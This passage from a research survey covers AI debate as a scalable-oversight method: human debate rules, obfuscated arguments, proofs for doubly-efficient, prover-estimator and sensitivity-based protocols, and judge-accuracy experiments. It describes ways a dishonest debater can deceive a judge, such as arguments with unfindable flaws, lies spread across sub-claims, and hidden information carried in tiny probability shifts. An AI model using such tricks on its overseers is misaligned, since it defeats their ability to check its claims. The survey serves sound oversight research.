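Splitting the claims caused some errors. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. The review made this clear, but only through scattered clues that no 200-character quotation could convey. In another review, a long paragraph about a woman's daily humiliations left readers with a good impression of the film, although no single sentence praised it. Splitting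 could weaken the AI's case for the kidney drug in the same way, because that case is built from many weak signs.

### Rules for human debaters

Barnes and colleagues set a higher standard for OpenAI's debates about physics. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Limiting each round to one disputed claim was not enough, because dishonest debaters found ways around each new rule and the researchers had to keep adding more.

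A debater could make several true claims that were misleading together, so the researchers let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. A debater could also keep the debate going forever by returning to the same question, so the researchers deducted a small part of the score for choosing which claim to pursue. Debaters could also benefit from overstating their confidence in uncertain claims. If something has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. A scoring rule that heavily punishes confident mistakes removes this advantage if debaters try to maximise their average score rather than their number of wins.

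The most ambitious addition was cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent. Suppose a debater, Bob, falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but he has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in that range is 7. Bob would like to choose the meaning after seeing which part of his claim his opponent, Alice, attacks, but his earlier copy has to choose before then.

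Human debaters cannot be copied, so a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement could answer instead. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Like the original result, this assumes that the honest debater can find any error, however long the argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

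That assumption began to fail when Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was fairly sure that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go further. Barnes believed this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

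Barnes and Christiano later found that a dishonest debater could build obfuscated arguments like this one, with a flaw that neither side can find, for all the physics questions they had been studying.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which because nobody has found a factor. He picks a half at random, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this about a thousand times until one number is left. The judge divides RSA-2048 by that number, which is almost certainly not a factor. Alice's last claim is then true, so she wins.

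Bob can protest that Alice's argument has a flaw somewhere, but Alice can say the same about his proof that the fast test is reliable. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof is correct, and so is almost every step she could check in Alice's argument. If the judge accepts "there is a flaw somewhere" as a refutation, either debater can defeat any long argument, including a true one. If she demands to see the flaw, Alice's false argument survives. Neither rule lets her tell which of the two arguments is sound.

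In this case, Bob may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in a short proof would be easy to find, while a factor of a huge number would not. Barnes and Christiano therefore did not expect RSA-2048 to be a problem for debate. The physics arguments were harder because the honest ones were also long and depended on many steps. One honest argument already had about thirty claims when less than half of it was written out. The largest disagreement over the probability of any final claim was between about 100% and 96%. If thirty independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 29%. A judge would therefore need to distinguish a 96% chance from near-certainty on questions she barely understands.

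A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument without any special insight. She picks a supporting claim that would be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, she has either found a true claim to defend or collected enough false ones to support almost anything.

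Checking random steps helps only with some arguments. If a thousand-step argument has one fatal flaw, a judge who checks ten steps has a 1% chance of finding it. If the conclusion can be false only when at least two hundred steps are wrong, ten checks will find an error in a false argument at least 89% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust large arguments whose conclusions hold even if many steps are wrong, or arguments short enough to check thoroughly. They believed that many important decisions have no justification of either sort.

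One reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument in advance, so that each could look for gaps in the other's. Barnes agreed that this works when the argument is short enough to write down. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI may become far too long when broken into steps a person can judge. Recursive debate was supposed to spare the debaters from writing out every step.

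Amplification has a similar problem. A person may split a question into sub-questions the AI can't answer, and she can't always tell the resulting wrong answer from a right one without going through the entire tree. In either method, the AI may know that an argument is bad without being able to show why. An experienced physicist may feel that an approach is likely to go wrong, but a judge who hasn't solved hundreds of problems has no reason to share that feeling. Barnes and Christiano suggested that researchers could either find a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without asking it to argue every case.

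## Protocols with proofs that honesty wins

Since 2023, theorists have defined several classes of argument of the kind Barnes and Christiano hoped for, and proved that an honest debater can win arguments in these classes with a limited amount of work. The proofs need exact definitions of "honest", "true" and "win", which the theorists get from a very simple model of the judge.

### The judge as a black box

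The proofs represent the judge as a "human judgment oracle", which takes a question and returns yes or no. The oracle is a black box, meaning that the proofs assume nothing about how the person arrives at her answers, so the only ways to learn an answer are to ask her or predict what she would say. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the oracle also stands for outside information such as search results and sensor readings.

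The debaters always argue about what a particular procedure would conclude if someone carried it out in full and consulted the oracle wherever it calls for judgment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Her procedure is to collect the studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a certain statistical analysis. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment, so that question goes to the oracle. The correct answer about caffeine is defined as whatever the full procedure yields with the human oracle's answers.

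Completeness means that if Alice's claim is correct, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. Soundness means that if her claim is wrong, an honest Bob can hold her chance of winning to at most s, whatever she does. c must be above one half and s below it. In the main theorem about doubly-efficient debate, c is 3/5 and s is 2/5. This margin is narrow, but a majority vote over about 130 debates on the same claim raises the honest side's chance of winning to about 99%.

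During training, the debaters consult the oracle by predicting a person's answer from what they have learned about people, while the judge consults it by asking a real person. Only the judge's questions take human time, so the designers try to keep them few. After training, the two AIs still debate, but no person takes part, and the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects to a step.

One AI would be enough if the procedure did not consult a black box. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows how a single untrusted machine can convince a checker of the result of any computation in PSPACE. But the method requires the computation's code, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem does not carry over to computations that may consult an arbitrary oracle. Nobody has the code for a person's judgment, and adding a second AI with the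 opposite interest is one way to make up for that.

### Writing out the whole argument

In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of the procedure, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins; otherwise, Alice wins. As the number of steps T grows, the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion, while the number of questions to the human stays constant. Alice cannot win with an obfuscated argument, because she has written out every step and Bob has time to check them all.

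People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the main theorem treats their answers as random. Alice now has to state the probability that a person would call a given study flawed. If she says 3/4 and Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. If Bob doesn't object, the debaters draw an answer at random using Alice's probability and continue from there. For the draw, copies of the two debaters each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The draw uses the fractional part of the sum, which is random as long as one of them chose honestly, so Alice can no longer choose the randomness herself, as she could in the original game.

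Small errors in Alice's probabilities could still add up over a long procedure, so the theorem uses a number K to bound their effect. If each of the oracle's probabilities changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ. The number of questions the person must answer grows with K² but not with T. However, K can be as large as T, and the judge saves effort only if K is well below √T.

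The number of human judgments needed does not grow, but it is still large. Under the published rules, the judge settles a disputed step with 192d² log 100 samples of human opinion, where d is 150K. Even if K is 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers to one question. Theorists usually care about how such numbers grow rather than about their constants, but anyone who wanted to run this version would have to reduce the constants enormously. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified the theorem, with different constants, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

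The most serious restriction is that Alice must be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. If the AI's 90% estimate for the kidney drug comes from a network's overall response to the records, there may be no such argument for it. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately what people would say.

Even where the theorem applies, Alice can misuse the judge's tolerance for small errors. The judge ignores any error in her probabilities smaller than 1/(4d), so she can shift each one slightly up or down without risk of losing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that these shifts can carry information unrelated to the question, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict on caffeine would be right, but the transcript would also convey whatever else Alice had chosen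 to put in it. The proposed remedy is for Bob to look for a persistent bias across several rounds, which limits how much Alice can convey this way but gives the judge more to do.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

Writing everything out gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the debaters spell out only the branch they disagree about. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, keeps the branches, but Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

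Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that it is correct. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob gives probabilities for these, including how likely they are to be true or false together. Alice then picks the sub-claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is least accurate and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach a question the human judge can answer.

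Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and most of the rewards depend on whether he is consistent. Suppose he gave a claim a probability of 0.3, but his probabilities for its parts imply 0.8. If Alice said 0.3 was too low, she earns the difference, 0.5, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said it was too high, she loses the same amount. In the last round, the person's answer replaces Bob's new figure. Alice also earns a small amount at the start, which increases with the probability Bob gives her answer.

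Under these rules, Alice no longer gains from the obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 is prime. Suppose she divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob now gives each claim a probability of 0.9 instead of guessing which one is false. If Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, she will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1, and wrong once in ten and lose 0.9, so on average she gains nothing unless she knows where the factor is.

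The same ten claims show how a dishonest Bob could hide a large lie when Alice is right, by spreading it over many parts. Suppose the number is prime and Bob gives this a probability of 0. He then gives each of the ten parts 0.9 and adds that exactly one of the claims is false. His figures are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in this round, and the error left for her to expose shrinks from 1 to 0.1. Another split into ten would shrink it to 0.01.

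Bob can't do this if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In the example, ε is 0.1 and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10. The stakes multiply by ρ each round, so when Bob's lie is exposed, Alice gains more than he saved by spreading it across the sub-claims.

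This definition changed in 2026. The 2025 version defined stability by conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one sub-claim is given the answers to others, and this led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found and repaired the error. The new definition uses each sub-claim's probability on its own and allows the errors to be coordinated in any way, including Bob's trick of making exactly one claim false.

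The corrected theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. If Alice can answer every sub-claim that comes up and splits the question stably, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of levels. If she is sometimes wrong, some Bob can limit her average reward to that amount multiplied by her accuracy, plus a small error. Against that Bob, an Alice who is right on 80% of questions earns at most about 80% of what an honest Alice is guaranteed. This incentive favors honesty but is weak, since with ρ at 4 and three levels the guaranteed reward is only 1/256 of the final stake.

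The theorem is less helpful for finding this Bob. The bound on his computing effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. For ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion, so each split must have few sub-claims. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. This requires the true answers, so the construction cannot be carried out. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

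The guarantee against false claims does not require stability, so Alice gains nothing by making a false argument fragile. The stability requirement puts her at a disadvantage when a claim is true but she has only fragile arguments for it. Long mathematical proofs are a typical example, because one bad step ruins the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of a dispute and use debate for the rest.

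In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator under these rules. Both were copies of a language model with about a billion parameters, the questions were about long passages of text, and stronger models took the place of the person. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training does not reliably reach the equilibria the theory describes. The result is a warning, but the test was weak. The model was so small that, before training, it sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on the stronger models' verdicts instead of on the debate's rewards.

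### Testing how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies Bob's task further. Its protocol covers the same class of questions as prover-estimator debate, but Bob follows a fixed procedure and never has to estimate whether a sub-claim is true.

In their example, an AI has carried out a social science project, and the dispute is over whether one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet this test. Bob has read none of them. If the main claim is false, at most 49 papers meet the test, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that it is one of her errors is therefore at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1/4.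 The measure of fragility, again written ρ, is the inverse of this chance, so here it is about 4.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers meet the test, being wrong about one of those 50 would overturn the majority. Bob's chance of picking that paper would be only 1/50, and ρ would be 50. The rules set a limit on ρ in advance, and Alice loses at once if her argument exceeds it. With a limit of 4, a claim of 50 out of 99 is too fragile to accept.

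The calculation works for any rule that combines the sub-claims, not just a majority vote. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, making the sum of the weights, ρ, as small as possible while ensuring that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. For 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is about 3.9. If the rule required all 99 papers to support the claim, each would need a weight of 1, and ρ would be 99. Mathematicians call this quantity fractional block sensitivity, and it is the ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

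Once Bob has picked a paper, he and Alice debate whether it is sound and supports the claim. Alice splits this question into parts as well, and Bob picks one of them in the same way. At the last level, the person answers the remaining question, and Alice loses if her answer differs. If a claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance at each level of picking another false claim. With three levels, he therefore has at least a 1/4³, or 1/64, chance of catching a false main claim. If each split has 99 sub-claims, checking every branch would take 99³ = 970,299 questions. Holding the debate 293 times, with one question to the person each time, would give Bob at least a 99% chance of catching a false main claim.

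An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. In the engineer's calculation, r would be 0.99 and survival would have a likelihood ratio of 100. The proof gives r here, so nobody has to estimate it from test debates.

The protocol suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, which the 2018 game and Ought's rule handled badly. A few weak papers do no harm, but some true claims lose. If 60 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the agreed rule counts it as justified, but ρ is 60/11, or about 5.5, so an honest Alice fails the test. She could pass by falsely listing six more papers, and Bob would have only a 1 in 11 chance of picking one of the six. Raising the limit from 4 to 6 would let her win honestly, but 4³ = 64 would become 6³ = 216.

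#### Two kinds of guarantee

In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a best choice whatever the other side does. Alice wins against any Bob if she makes a true claim and supports it with a suitable argument. Bob has a single strategy that, over enough debates, defeats a false claim by any Alice.

Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, named after the economist Stackelberg's model of a leader and a follower. Alice commits to a strategy first, and Bob then chooses his reply. For every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her from profiting, but a different Alice may need a different Bob. Similarly, every move in rock-paper-scissors loses to some other move, but no single move beats all the others. In training, Bob would have to adapt each time Alice changed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Li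 and colleagues expect training towards dominant strategies to be much more stable.

The newer soundness result also holds for each question separately. The earlier one holds only on average over a range of questions, so Alice could still gain by giving a false answer to a particular one.

#### Why better rules would not help much

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better as long as human judgment is a black box. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, let the checker see the whole tree of sub-claims, and count every question put to the oracle. If each split has fragility ρ and there are d levels, a checker who is right with probability 1 − e must ask at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 99% reliability requires at least 63 questions. If all 99 sub-claims at each split had to be true, the minimum would be about 951,000.

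The bound holds because errors can lie wherever the checker is least likely to look. If the checker asks too few questions, it usually sees the same answers whether the main claim is true or false. The bound also counts the questions Bob answers himself by predicting what the person would say. It therefore applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the person answers only one question but Bob has to answer the other 970,298.

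Better protocols would need additional knowledge. Bob might be able to spot errors without asking about them one at a time, or human judgment might have some regular structure that debaters could exploit. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could use the methods behind IP = PSPACE, because that would require being able to "read the code" of a person's judgment.

#### Doing without the opponent

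All these proofs show that an honest debater can win, which doesn't help if both debaters lie. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate's assumption of two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic. Their alternative uses one AI and works when the procedure is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The AI states all the oracle's answers and proves that they lead to the result it claims. A false result would then need many false answers, so a checker can catch some by testing a random sample.

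Guan and colleagues reduced the work this takes by letting the checker return the AI to a saved earlier state between questions. The AI can't adjust one answer to fit another because it doesn't remember the other question. In a test on procedures with up to 67 million oracle questions, the checker needed a median of about 76 oracle questions. The oracle was a program that recognised handwritten digits, which is easier to consult than a person. The method removes the need for an honest opponent, but robustness restricts the arguments in much the same way as a limit on ρ does.

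### Reading only a few bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits from the input and transcript combined that the judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

Their basic protocol applies to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts these outputs or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For example, if Alice wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 gives 1, the judge can see the error without looking at any other gate. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, its two inputs and the output Alice wrote for it. For a circuit with s gates, that takes about log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates.

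The debaters can argue over the judge's own deliberation in the same way. If the judge evaluates debates by following a known program, Alice can write out what the program would do with the transcript, and Bob can point to a mistaken step. The judge then checks only that step and reads almost none of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this idea to prove that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of stored advice for each input length.

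The judge can't read many fewer bits than that. If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length n, she must read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting her choose at random which bits to read could lower that minimum by only about three.

Like the 2018 work, these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they don't address obfuscated arguments. They also assume everyone knows the judge's program. When the judge is a person, Alice would have to write out the judge's thinking gate by gate, and nobody could tell whether a given gate was right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters, opaque judges and questions about human values as open problems.

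### What everyone accepts before the debate begins

In both protocols that split a claim, an aggregation rule turns the verdicts on the sub-claims into a verdict on the claim. Li and colleagues assume that "all parties agree on" this rule at the beginning. By definition, the rule must give the right answer whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right. Doubly-efficient debate has no separate aggregation rule. The written procedure serves this purpose, and the debaters may challenge only whether Alice followed it.

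The physician and the AI disagree about this kind of rule. Suppose the half-million records come from 99 hospitals, and Alice claims that in 90 of them, patients on the drug lost kidney function more slowly. Under a majority rule, ρ is 90/41, or about 2.2, so the argument is extremely stable. The physician may accept all 90 findings and still reject the conclusion, because doctors at every hospital could have given the drug to healthier patients. She objects to the rule, but the theorem applies only if she agreed to it before the debate, which would have meant giving up her objection.

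The oracle settles the rest of the conflict in the same way, by stipulation. The person's answers to the final questions define what is correct, so an honest debater is one whose statements match what she would say. If the debate depends on whether an unexplained pattern is good evidence and the physician answers no, then no is the right answer in the theorem's sense. If another physician answered yes, the same proof would guarantee the opposite verdict, and it gives no reason to prefer one physician's standard to the other's.

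The person can still answer incorrectly when asked only a few questions. Having more time for each should reduce careless mistakes, but the protocols gain their efficiency by making a great deal depend on each answer. If the person is wrong about 1% of the final questions, and Alice answers according to the facts instead of predicting those mistakes, she has about a 5% chance of never meeting one of the person's errors in the 293 debates that were enough to expose a false claim, so she would do better to say what the person believes.

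## What judges gained in experiments on texts, mathematics and code

In the proofs, the judge's answers define what is true, so she can't be wrong. Experiments test judges who can be wrong, by having people or weaker AI models judge debates about questions with known answers and counting the right verdicts. The results depend a great deal on what the judge could check. Debate has helped fairly consistently since 2023 when there is an information gap, meaning that the debaters have read a text the judge cannot see. It has helped much less consistently with a skill gap, where everyone has the same problem in front of them but the debaters are better at it.

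### Stories that only the debaters had read

Most experiments on information gaps use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debate researchers mostly picked science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters and kept only the hard questions. Readers with unlimited time got these questions right, but most readers who had 45 seconds to search the story got them wrong. For each debate, the researchers reduced the choices to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

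The earliest results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, but excerpts that people had picked from the text did. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without any arguments as with them.

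Those judges could look at the story for a short time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists this among the differences from the next experiment, by Michael and colleagues, whose judges could not read the story at all but could question the debaters. Either difference might explain why Michael and colleagues found a positive result.

Michael and his co-authors recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotations. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. Her score was the base-2 logarithm of her final probability for the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who gave the right answer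 50% scored −1 and one who gave it 5% scored about −4.3, so judges had good reason not to exaggerate their confidence.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The team also developed consultancy four months after it began collecting debates, so it didn't run the two conditions side by side.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges found the right answer 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued against it, but only 74% of the time when the consultant argued for it. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

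A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a positive result with AI debaters. Khan and colleagues made GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of each argument and having another model choose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates and consultancies each had three rounds and a 900-word limit. The researchers selected 21 human judges from 30 recruits by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers.

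| Debaters | Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

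Michael and colleagues did not test judges without arguments, but the stories are fictional and the judges had little basis for choosing an answer. In 91% of debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Neither team tested people who had the text. Both estimated the figures in that column, based partly on how well QuALITY's own readers had done.

These percentages are outdated because GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are far behind current models, but the effect of making the AI more persuasive may last longer. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters of different strengths. Debaters did better when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When copies of the same model debated each other, more persuasive models made judges more accurate, whereas in consultancy they made judges less accurate. This is the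 best evidence from these early experiments that refuting a lie can be easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues had said researchers must test whether this is true in each setting.

The human sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, which Michael and colleagues examined, suggest why the trends differ. In 52% of those consultancies, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilful consultant would hide it better. In 46% of those debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and a more skilful one would find it. But a more skilful liar might also find tricks that these debaters missed. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have been so accurate in debates partly because dishonest debaters played badly or gave up too soon. Khan and colleagues add that their models had already been trained in ways that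 encourage honesty, and that debate might work less well with deceptive models.

### What a verified quotation settles

Both experiments gave the judge some evidence that did not depend on trusting a debater. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program compared every marked quotation with the story. Judges saw exact matches labelled as verified and all others as unverified, and were told to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues highlighted certified quotations in yellow and listed them beside the debate in the order they appear in the story.

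The debaters argue over a fixed body of evidence. They can leave passages out but can't forge them, which is the situation Milgrom and Roberts studied. The judge and both debaters also accept in advance that the story's text overrides anything a debater says about it. If Alice claims that the captain never left the ship, and Bob quotes a sentence in which the captain walks across the landing field, the judge doesn't need to decide whether Bob is honest, only to trust the program that checked his quotation against the story.

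The program can't show the judge what the words mean. The sentence might describe a dream, or the captain might have a twin. Ought's judges had this problem with the review that called adult activists "kids". An opponent can quote the surrounding sentences, but that may not be enough.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by giving an AI judge arguments without quotations, quotations without arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, so the debaters' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find a debate without them unnatural to read. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar result with human judges, who benefited from excerpts but not from arguments.

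In the New York experiment, judges of debates did better than judges of consultancies, even though they saw less of the story. The human consultants quoted about 402 characters of new text per round, against 362 for the two debaters together, and a whole consultancy revealed 5.8% of the story on average, against 3.5% for a debate. An opponent therefore seems to add more than extra quotations. The opponent supplies passages that the other side would rather leave out, and a claim that the opponent doesn't challenge gains some credibility even without a quotation.

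Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. The same problem arises when two AIs describe a picture that the judge cannot see. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) tested such debates and warns that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with invented descriptions.

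Letting a judge check a few facts does not necessarily make her harder to mislead. In a small experiment from 2026, two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents. The debaters had read descriptions of the continents and the judge had not, but the judge could submit a limited number of factual claims to another model, which had the descriptions and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". When the judge was the same size as the debaters, the dishonest debater won only 1.9% of debates with no checks allowed, about 9% with one or two, and 5.3% with five. When the judge was much smaller, the dishonest debater won 18.6% of debates without checks and 26.1% with two.

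Some of the harm came from badly worded checks. One judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a certain penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed, so the fact-checking model answered "no". The honest debater was right about the penalty but now looked unreliable. In other debates, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and, once it was confirmed, trusted that debater about everything else. The smaller judge mostly made this second kind of mistake.

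With twenty questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, so the danger seems to be having only a few checks and choosing them poorly. But the experiment had no direct-answering baseline, and the wording of the answers may have helped a judge that knew nothing about a continent get 98% of verdicts right, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Human readers of fact-checks make similar mistakes.

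A hospital database could verify each of the physician's patient records in the same way, but she never doubted those.

### The consultant who has to be wrong half the time

Zhang and colleagues, summarising this literature, say that judges do worse in consultancy "when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time". That condition has a large effect on the comparison. In the New York data, judges were right in 74% of consultancies overall, but in 60% of those with a dishonest human consultant. Assuming equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, judges must have been right in about 88% of the consultancies with an honest one.

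Now suppose the consultants had chosen their own answers and been right nine times in ten. The judge would have been right 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% of the time, or about 85%, which is slightly better than the 84% for debate. The two protocols would break even if consultants were right about 86% of the time. And a judge who simply believed a consultant of the 90% sort would do better than either, at 90%. (The calculation supposes that judges remain as suspicious as they were when half the consultants were lying. They would probably relax, which would help them with the honest consultants and hurt them with the others.)

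The usual baseline therefore understates how accurate people would be with an ordinary AI adviser, which makes debate look better by comparison. But the designers of debate also want to know what a protocol would reward in training. To measure this, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, score a protocol by how much it favours truth-telling over deception, rather than by the judge's accuracy alone. They argue that earlier experiments, mostly on debate, don't carry over to other protocols.

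The same New York figures give a rough idea of such a score. An honest human consultant convinced the judge about 88% of the time and a dishonest one 40%, so honesty raised a consultant's chance of winning by 48 percentage points. In debate, the honest side won 84% of the time and the dishonest side 16%, a difference of 68 points. To measure the effect for consultants, researchers have to observe them arguing for each answer, so assigning answers at random is a reasonable way to test incentives, even though it makes the baseline unfair as a forecast.

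Open consultancy, in which the AI defends whichever answer it prefers, has the opposite weakness. A model that current training has made fairly honest will usually prefer the right answer, so the judge's high accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate the judge would be after the model was trained further on the judge's approval. In a discussion of the 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues, one commenter proposed a harder test. The consultant would write eight arguments for each answer and submit whichever of the sixteen the judge would find most convincing, even if it supported the false answer. The commenter thought this somewhat unrealistic because it gives the consultant a perfect model of the judge, which current systems lack.

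### When the judge can see everything

The stories are good material for studying an information gap, but a future AI system may have the same evidence as its judge and understand it better. Kenton and colleagues studied both situations in 2024, with weaker language models judging stronger ones on nine tasks. Some were reading tasks like QuALITY, and the others covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images.

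Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on the reading tasks where the judge could not see the text, and the results were mixed on tasks without hidden information. When the researchers made the comparison with consultancy fairer by letting the AIs choose which answer to defend, debate still convinced judges of the wrong answer less often than consultancy did.

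Direct answering is a much stronger baseline when the judge can see all the relevant information. A judge who has not read a story can only guess, so almost any true information about it will improve her answer. A judge given an algebra problem can try to solve it herself, so the debate has to improve on her own attempt. One debater will argue for a wrong answer and may talk her out of a right one. She may also have seen the problem before, which is why *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats the judge's belief before the debate as essential to measuring the debate's effect.

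Stronger debaters made judges more accurate in the 2024 experiments, though by less than Khan and colleagues had found. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The judge's success rose with its general ability, while the debaters' success stayed about the same however capable they were. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate, partly because none of their models had been trained for it.

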